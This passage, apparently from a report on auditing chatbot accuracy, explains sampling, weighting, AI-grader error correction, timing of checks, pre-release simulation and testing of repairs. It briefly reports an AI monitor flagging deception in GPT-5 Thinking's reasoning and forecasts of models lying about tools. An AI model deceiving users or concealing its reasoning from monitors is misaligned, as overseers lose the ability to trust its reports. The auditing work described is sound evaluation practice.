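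The method works only if every answer has some chance of selection and the auditor knows that chance. If the auditor samples only common questions, weighting can't correct the estimate, because the rare ones had no chance of selection. Very small chances can also make the estimate unreliable. If the auditor checked only two of the 10,000 rare answers and one was wrong, that error would represent 5,000 wrong answers and could double the estimate.

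Weighting also helps when a test set doesn't resemble real use. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) tested an assistant that answers questions about government procedures in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala. More than a third of the 200 test questions had no answer in the state's catalogue, but only about one in eight real queries asked about services outside the state's remit. The system handled 93.0% of the test questions safely, meaning it offered the right procedure among its first five suggestions or avoided giving a wrong one. Weighting the results to match real traffic raised this to 94.6%. The difference was small because the system did almost equally well on both kinds of question.

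### Choosing questions in proportion to volume

Outsiders rarely have the query log, but they may have a list of questions with estimated counts. They can pick questions from the list at random, with each question's chance of selection proportional to its estimated count, and ask the system those questions.

Suppose a list contains a match result with 700 queries, a celebrity's age with 250 and the honey question with 50. The auditor assigns the numbers 1 to 700 to the match, 701 to 950 to the celebrity and 951 to 1,000 to honey, then draws random numbers. If 812 comes up, the auditor asks the AI for the celebrity's age. If the celebrity comes up again, the auditor collects a fresh answer and counts that too. Because popular questions come up more often, the share of wrong answers estimates the traffic-weighted error rate without further weighting.

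Financial auditors have long used a version of this method called monetary-unit sampling, in which they select individual dollars rather than invoices. Suppose a company's customers owe it $1 million and the auditor wants about 100 checks. The auditor picks a random starting point, takes every 10,000th dollar from there, and examines the invoice each one belongs to. A $100 invoice has a 1% chance of selection, a $5,000 invoice has a 50% chance, and any invoice of $10,000 or more is certain to be selected. If a $5,000 invoice should have been $4,000, the auditor records an error of 20%, much as an AI auditor might find that a system gets a question wrong 20% of the time.

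Monetary-unit sampling is good at finding overstated invoices but poor at finding understated ones. It will almost certainly miss an invoice recorded as $10 that should have been $10,000, and it cannot select one that nobody recorded. Auditors of AI answers likewise cannot select questions missing from their list, including any that became popular after the list was compiled.

If the list omits the rare band in the example, the auditor will find an error rate of about 3.3% for the other 90% of traffic. The overall rate could be anywhere from 3% (if the system gets every rare question right) to 13% (if it gets them all wrong). Reporting that range is better than assuming the missing questions resemble the others.

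An auditor who wants to estimate harm instead of the error rate can multiply each question's count by its severity weight before drawing the sample.

### What small samples can rule out

The Tlaxcala assistant handled 380 queries over eight weeks in early 2026, mostly by filling in fixed templates. A language model wrote 40 of the answers. Two analysts who had not worked on the system checked all 40 for invented numbers, such as a wrong fee, and found none. Because there were only 40 answers, Cruz Degante could rule out only rates above 8.8%.

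The limit applies to what the model would do if it kept running. The analysts had checked every answer it wrote in those eight weeks, so they knew that none of those answers contained invented numbers. They also found a different fault in three of the 40 answers, which left out details that didn't involve numbers.

In a separate sample of 40 answers, the analysts judged 38 (95%) fully accurate. The uncertainty range for the true rate is 83.1% to 99.4%, so the system could be giving a faulty answer as often as one time in six or less than one time in 100. A reader who saw only the 95% figure would not know the range was this wide.

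### Claims, answers and conversations

An error rate also depends on what the auditor counts. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) describe a persuasion experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy using facts and evidence. AI software then extracted 12,681 factual claims from the chatbot's messages, searched the web for evidence and scored each claim from 0 to 100. A claim passed if it scored above 50.

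| What to count | Result |
|---|---|
| Claims that passed | 95.7% |
| Average share of claims that passed within a conversation | 96.2% |
| Conversations in which every claim passed | 74.7% (1,081 of 1,448) |

The first and last figures describe the same chatbot, but one sounds much better than the other. The median conversation contained seven claims. If each claim independently had a 4.3% chance of failing, about a quarter of seven-claim conversations would contain at least one failure. The last figure is the most relevant to someone who acts on everything the chatbot says. The share of claims that fail is more useful for comparing systems whose answers differ in length.

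The failure rate also depended on the cutoff. Of the 545 claims that failed, 284 scored exactly 50. If a score of 50 had counted as a pass, the failure rate would have fallen from 4.3% to 2.1%. The software may have found no clear evidence about many of these borderline claims, and an audit should report claims without clear evidence separately.

Claims from one conversation are also not independent, since a chatbot that misunderstands a policy may get several facts about it wrong. Ignoring this can make an audit look more precise than it is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accounted for this dependence and got a range of 95.3% to 96.1%, hardly wider than without the adjustment. The range can widen much more if an auditor collects hundreds of answers to only a few questions.

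These figures are not estimates of how accurate chatbots are in general. The researchers chose 60 policies on which an earlier study had found people fairly easy to persuade, and the chatbot was instructed to fill its messages with evidence.

### Laboratories' tests on real questions

AI companies can sample their own traffic, and OpenAI has published some results. Its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* covers GPT-5, released in August 2025, and older models.

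| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 (main version) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column is useful because a model can make fewer errors by saying less. GPT-5 Thinking made more correct claims per answer than GPT-4o, so its lower error rate was not just a result of shorter answers.

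OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes a similar test of GPT-5.2 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access looked for errors. The website Aigazine reported that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong and that 5.8% of its answers contained a major error.

According to the same website, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong in the December test, and 7.3% of its answers had a major error. In the August chart, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. An update to the model is unlikely to explain both the fall in wrong claims and the rise in answers with a major error. OpenAI may have used different prompts, a different grader or a different way of splitting answers into claims, so comparing models within one test is safer than comparing them across tests.

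Representative prompts also don't guarantee representative answers. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 Thinking gave 30% fewer answers with errors than its predecessor, but noted that it had used the highest reasoning setting and turned on web search. People who use faster settings may see more mistakes.

Some of OpenAI's later tests focus on difficult cases. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a website that collects published claims, records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. That could mean a fall in the error rate from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to 0.95%.

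OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test on conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged mistake. OpenAI warns that error rates on this test are much higher than in ordinary use. Like a fact-checker's list, the test uses cases where someone already suspected an error, so it is good for checking whether known problems persist. But it will miss questions that earlier models answered correctly and the new one gets wrong.

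### How far to trust AI graders

Measuring a small improvement takes more answers than people can reasonably check. An auditor would need about 6,700 randomly chosen answers from each version of the system to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 4%. Developers therefore use AI graders, whose mistakes can distort the result.

Suppose a grader flags 84% of wrong answers and also, by mistake, 2% of correct ones. In 10,000 answers, it would flag:

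| True error rate | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 420 | 190 | 6.1% |
| 1% | 84 | 198 | 2.8% |

The better the system, the more the false alarms matter. At a true rate of 1%, the grader nearly triples the apparent error rate, and most of the answers it flags are correct. An auditor who knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake can correct the result:

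$$\text{True error rate} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}$$

In the second row, this gives (2.82% − 2%) ÷ (84% − 2%), which is 1%. To measure the detection rate, people have to check a random sample of the answers the grader passed as well as those it flagged.

OpenAI reported that an AI monitor looking for deception in GPT-5 Thinking's reasoning flagged about 2.1% of responses. On a separate set of test conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. If it were equally accurate on real traffic, the true rate would be about 2.0%, because the false alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out. That is a big assumption, because a larger share of flags will be false if deception is rarer in real traffic than in the test set.

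An AI judge's rate of agreement with people can be misleading when errors are rare. In Tlaxcala, the judge agreed with the analysts on 36 of the 40 answers written by the language model. The analysts had found no fault with 37 of the 40, so a judge that approved every answer would have agreed with them on one more. Cruz Degante therefore also reports a measure that corrects for chance agreement, on which the judge scored 0.78 out of 1.

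Correlation can't show whether a grader is too lenient. The grading method that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used had a correlation of 0.84 with two professional fact-checkers' accuracy scores in an earlier study, so it usually ranked messages in a similar order. But a grader that scored everything ten points higher than the fact-checkers did would have a perfect correlation and could still pass many claims that should fail.

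Graders do much better when they are given the evidence. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which 15 models tried to reproduce PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. Working from memory, the models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 on a measure that weights PolitiFact's six ratings equally. Extra reasoning barely helped, and web search helped some models more than others. With summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best set-up scored 0.90, up from 0.27.

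Choosing among six ratings is harder than telling true from false, and newer models may do better. The summaries also came from the fact-checks whose ratings the models were trying to reproduce, so the study shows that models can apply good evidence, but not that they can find it. That result is encouraging for ranked checks, where an auditor can research a popular question once and give the evidence to a grader to use on hundreds of answers. But a random sample contains many questions that appear only once, so the grader usually has to find its own evidence.

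AI judges have other known biases. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to an answer's length and formatting, to the order in which answers appear, and to whether the judge's own model wrote them. The paper proposes a method for judges that choose the better of two answers. It estimates how likely each verdict is to match a person's and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. An auditor could do the same when checking for factual errors, but should also have people review some verdicts that look certain, because those can be wrong too.

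### Dividing the work

There is no single correct split between ranked and random checks, but a maker that can check 1,000 answers a month could reasonably start with 700 from the ranked list and 300 from a random sample, with 100 from each volume band. In the three-band example, the random sample would estimate the error rate to within about 2.3 percentage points each month. Combining three months of samples would reduce the margin to about 1.3 points, provided the system had not changed much during that time.

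A regulator deciding whether a system is accurate enough should make more of its checks random, perhaps all of them. A maker that already knows of many serious errors could put more effort into repairs for a while, but should keep some random checks because they can reveal problems the ranking would miss. If random checks find several errors on the same subject, the auditor can add that subject to the ranked list.

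The auditor should keep the results from the random sample separate from the results of checks prioritized by query volume. An answer selected for both should stay in the random sample, since removing it would make that sample less representative. The auditor should also draw a new random sample for each estimate, since the AI's maker may have corrected the answers in the old one.

### What an audit report should state

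Readers need the following information to judge an error rate:

- the system's version and settings, and the dates of the answers
- which answers the auditor could have selected, including the countries and languages covered, and which ones had no chance
- how the auditor chose the sample, and how the calculation allowed for different chances of selection
- whether the rate counts claims, answers or conversations
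- what counted as an error, and how the auditor treated refusals, omissions and claims without clear evidence
- how many answers the auditor checked, how many errors there were, and the margin of uncertainty
- who or what judged the answers, using what evidence, and how often the judge missed errors or raised false alarms
- who paid for the audit, and whether the maker knew the questions in advance

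By this standard, OpenAI's description of its GPT-5.2 test is useful but incomplete. OpenAI explains that the prompts represent real conversations, that an AI grader had web access, and that it counted both claims and answers. OpenAI does not say how many prompts it used or how often the grader was wrong. If the grader wrongly flagged even one correct claim in 200, false alarms would make up more than half of the 0.8% of claims that Aigazine reported as wrong.

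## When to check and when to check again

When a company corrects an AI answer, it helps only the people who ask the question afterwards. Those who already have the wrong answer may never ask again, so they miss the quick correction that worked best in Brashier and colleagues' experiments. An auditor deciding when to check a question therefore needs a rough estimate of how many people will still ask it.

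### The cost of delay

Suppose people ask a chatbot about a new rumour a million times in six weeks, and their questions rise and fall like the searches in the earlier six-week example. The chatbot gets 20% of its answers wrong, and a repair works 80% of the time. On average, a repair prevents this many wrong answers:

$$\text{Wrong answers averted} = N \times (1 - F) \times e \times r$$

Here *N* is the total number of times people ask, *F* is the share of those queries already made (the relative attention), *e* is the error rate and *r* is the chance that the repair works.

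| Repair at the end of | Already asked | Still to come | Wrong answers averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 5% | 950,000 | 152,000 |
| Week 2 | 25% | 750,000 | 120,000 |
| Week 3 | 65% | 350,000 | 56,000 |
| Week 4 | 85% | 150,000 | 24,000 |
| Week 5 | 95% | 50,000 | 8,000 |

Delaying the check from the end of week two to the end of week three adds 64,000 wrong answers. If people ask a question a steady 50,000 times a week and the chatbot gets 2% wrong, each week of delay adds only 800.

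The steady question still matters because people keep asking it. Correcting its answer prevents about 41,600 wrong answers over a year, more than correcting the rumour at the end of week four would. By then, an auditor with time for only one of the two should choose the steady question, but an auditor who will get to both should still start with the rumour, because delaying the steady question adds so few wrong answers.

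Nobody knows *F* while a rumour is still growing, but the auditor can estimate how many preventable wrong answers another day's wait would allow by multiplying today's question count by the error rate and the chance of a successful repair. The result is about 9,100 a day in the rumour's busiest week, compared with about 114 a day for the steady question.

A sensible rule is to look for sudden rises in question counts every day and test those questions immediately, and to check steady questions on a schedule. If the auditor checks a steady question every four weeks, a new error will last two weeks on average before the auditor catches it, producing 1,600 wrong answers. Checking every 13 weeks raises the average to 5,200 wrong answers. That may be acceptable for a celebrity's age, but not for a drug question with a severity weight of 100.

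Error rates may also be higher during surges. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a study of 12,542 answers from four popular chatbots to prompts about news, public affairs and everyday consumer questions. According to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, the chatbots failed on accuracy for 26% of "evergreen" prompts and 44% of breaking-news prompts. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. These figures probably overstate the error rate for the questions people ask most, but the gap between evergreen and breaking-news prompts is another reason to check surges first.

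### Full Fact's before-and-after trial

A trial by Full Fact shows how AI answers can change around the time a fact-check appears. From February 2026, its reporters wrote neutral questions that a reader might ask about claims they were checking. They asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT these questions just before publishing each article, and again afterwards to see whether the answers had improved.

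In the first five months, Full Fact counted 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication and six after. Some entries cover several models, so the 33 represent about 60 wrong answers. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said that a fake picture of a Ryanair plane's window was real. All three Gemini models and ChatGPT mistook a video of a September 2025 march for one from May 2026.

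Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right after Full Fact published its article. Grok also corrected its answer about an AI-generated image of burning ambulances, citing the fact-check. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still said that a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission was real. Five of the six errors after publication were old mistakes like this one. The sixth was a new mistake by Grok, which had wrongly attributed a remark about Britain's "moral compass" to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. It corrected the attribution but then said that Mamdani was not the mayor.

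Full Fact did not publish the total number of questions, so the trial's error rate is unknown. If its reporters asked all five models 100 questions before publication, 60 wrong answers would be an error rate of 12%, but with 300 questions it would be 4%.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the fact-checks. A model that is wrong half the time will often seem to correct itself when asked again, and other news organisations may have debunked the same claim in the meantime. The answers that cited Full Fact are better evidence that the fact-checks helped. They fit Stanford's finding that models judge claims far more accurately when given summaries of fact-checks.

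OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had not tested what ordinary users see. The reporters used an application programming interface (API), which developers use to connect their own software to a model. OpenAI added that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos. This added objection is important because 27 of the 33 errors before publication concerned pictures or videos. A model that could not open the post may have been guessing from the wording of the question. It should have told the user that it couldn't see the picture, but failing to do so is a different fault from failing to recognise a fake.

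Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its own tests of the same claims on the Gemini website "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran those tests after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when fact-checks were already online, so they don't show what answers the website would have given on the first day. The models' age doesn't fully explain the errors either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three, made mistakes in seven of the 33 cases.

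An auditor repeating the trial could avoid most of these problems by using the public apps, attaching the images, asking each question several times and recording every answer, including the correct ones.

### Testing before release

A fact-checker usually has to wait until a politician has made a speech, but an AI company can test a model before anyone uses it. Fixing an error then prevents the most wrong answers, because no user has received one yet. The simplest test is to ask the new model the top-ranked questions and compare its answers with the evidence already collected.

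A company can also replay real conversations with a new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. It then uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

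OpenAI recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, and tested the method retrospectively on earlier models. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. A few forecasts were off by much more. The forecasts covered behaviours such as lying about tools and producing banned content, not factual errors in general, but a company could grade the same replies for accuracy.

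Replaying conversations is less useful for any one question. The honey question, at one message in 1.9 million, might not appear in a sample of a million conversations, so the company should test it separately. Old conversations also can't include questions about later events. OpenAI acknowledges that a world event can change what people ask, and that web searches are hard to reproduce because pages keep changing. Tests before release therefore work best for questions people ask at a steady rate, and the company still needs to watch for surges afterwards.

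Outsiders can do a rougher version of this test once they can use the model. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with several OpenAI models. Their estimates were typically within about a factor of three of the rates in OpenAI's private data, even though the conversations were two to three years old. But the errors were about 37 times as large for six categories, including "fabricated facts", as for the rest. WildChat may be good enough for comparing some kinds of behaviour, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often a model makes things up.

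### Checking obscure claims quietly

An AI auditor can privately test a chatbot on an obscure falsehood and report any mistake to the company. This avoids the publicity that makes fact-checkers hesitate.

Publicity can also affect AI answers. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, posted an invented ranking of technology journalists by hot-dog-eating skill, with himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it. He then wrote a BBC article saying the ranking was false. When a Business Insider journalist tried to take the title by writing about another fictional contest, the AI answer still named Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he suggested that the BBC article had strengthened his position in search results because it repeated the claim while denying it.

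That is one person's guess about a joke, and Full Fact found several cases where publishing a correction improved the answers. Still, it makes sense to tell the company about an obscure error first, and to publish if the company doesn't fix it or the claim begins to spread. The auditor should also test other companies' systems, because a private report to one company doesn't help people who use another company's system.

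### Checking again after an update

An answer that was correct last month can be wrong today even if the facts haven't changed, because the company may have changed the model or how it searches. An update can also improve one aspect of the answers while making another worse.

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test by the AI start-up Oumi for the *New York Times*. Oumi checked AI Overviews on 4,326 searches in October 2025, then again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%, which made correct answers harder for users to confirm.

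Google objected that the questions came from SimpleQA, a test that contains some errors and does not resemble what people search for. The questions are also unusually difficult, since each was chosen only if at least one AI model failed it. Oumi checked the answers with its own AI model, which could also have made mistakes. These are good reasons not to treat 91% as Google's overall accuracy, but they matter less when comparing the two dates, as long as the questions and grading stayed the same.

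A higher average can hide new errors. Suppose a system answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly before an update and 910 afterwards. The update may have fixed 60 answers and broken none, or fixed 100 and broken 40. An auditor who rechecks only the earlier failures would miss those 40. After a major update, the auditor should retest every question at the top of the ranked list, including those the system used to get right.

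Outsiders don't always know when an update has happened. Full Fact, for example, could not tell which versions people were using in the apps. An auditor can ask a small, fixed set of questions every week and bring forward the next full check if the results suddenly change.

AI Overviews can differ for identical searches made seconds apart, so the auditor needs several answers from before the update and several from after it. If the system used to be wrong 20% of the time and nothing has changed, 14 new answers have about a 96% chance of including at least one error, so 14 correct answers are fairly good evidence of an improvement.

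### Repairs that cover only the test questions

A company may fix only the answers an auditor reported and leave answers to similar questions unchanged. Google's response to complaints about liver tests shows how hard it can be to tell whether this has happened.

In January 2026, the *Guardian* reported that Google's AI Overviews gave "normal" ranges for liver blood tests without accounting for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Someone with serious liver disease could wrongly conclude that their result was healthy. Google removed the overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and a similar query about liver function tests. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) noted that the removal applied to specific phrases, not to all health searches.

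According to the news site Storyboard18, the *Guardian* found that "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" could still produce summaries. Several hours after the newspaper's report, none of the variations tested produced a summary, but Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode. The British Liver Trust (2026), a charity that had identified the problem in early 2025, welcomed the change but warned that other wordings might still produce misleading answers.

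Google said its clinicians had found that in many instances the information in these answers "was not inaccurate", according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). In a statement quoted by the diabetes charity DRWF, Google also said that it does not comment on individual removals. Xu and colleagues point out that Google does not publish its criteria for showing or withholding an overview. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether Google blocked a few phrases, adjusted a broader rule or changed the system for some other reason.

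Removing an incorrect AI answer can be reasonable, because people no longer see the mistake and ordinary search results may be better. But removal doesn't correct the underlying system, and the mistake could return in another wording or product. Microsoft's summaries also disappeared for the failed queries NPR had shown it. DuckDuckGo told NPR that it asks users to flag answers and fixes them "continuously", but this approach will miss errors users don't notice.

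Removals can also make a repeated test look much better than it should. Suppose a search engine shows summaries for 14 of an auditor's 30 questions, and eight of those summaries are wrong. If the company removes those eight, all six remaining summaries are correct and the error rate falls from 57% to zero, although no answer has improved. The auditor should report missing answers separately.

A narrow repair can let through more wrong answers than a long delay. In the earlier rumour example, suppose the company fixes only the exact wordings in the auditor's report, which account for 10% of the questions. If it does this at the end of week two, and the repair always works for those wordings, it prevents only 15,000 wrong answers. A broader repair a week later, with an 80% chance of working, would prevent 56,000 on average.

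### How to test a repair

Researchers who edit facts inside AI models already test whether a repair works only for the question it was made for. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) checks whether an edited model gives the new answer to the original question, whether it also gives that answer to rephrased versions, and whether its answers about unrelated facts stay the same. The same three checks apply when a company repairs its system another way, such as by changing the search results the model reads.

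Another useful test is to ask the opposite question. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) found that when a question's meaning was reversed, edited models gave the new answer almost as often as they did for the original question, even though it no longer made sense. The edits seemed to teach the models to produce a particular response rather than understand a new fact.

For the honey question, a set of tests might look like this:

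| Question | Correct answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Can babies have honey at six months? | No | The reported error |
| honey 6 month old safe | No | A different wording |
| How much honey can I give my six-month-old? | None | A false assumption |
| Is honey unsafe for a six-month-old? | Yes | The opposite question |
| Can my two-year-old have honey? | Yes | A nearby fact that should not change |

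The last question would reveal a repair that made the chatbot warn everyone against honey. The auditor also needs to read each answer to the end. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) counts an edit as successful only if the old answer is absent, because an edited model may begin with the new answer and later return to the old one.

An auditor should also keep some questions unpublished. Suppose the auditor finds 40 questions on related subjects with an average error rate of 20%, picks 20 at random to send to the company, and holds back the rest. After the repair, the results might show one of two patterns:

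| | Before | After a narrow repair | After a broad repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions sent to the company | 20% | 1% | 4% |
| Questions held back | 20% | 19% | 5% |

An auditor who tested only the first group would prefer the narrow repair, even though it left the rest of the subject almost unchanged.

The company can't investigate errors it hasn't seen, so an auditor who holds questions back should still send it enough examples to show what is going wrong, with the evidence for the correct answers. The held-back questions become less secret each time the auditor uses them, because they appear in the company's logs. The auditor should replace some of them after every round, and ask them from ordinary accounts so that the company can't easily pick them out. A company auditing its own system can do much the same by keeping the held-back questions from the staff who fix the errors.
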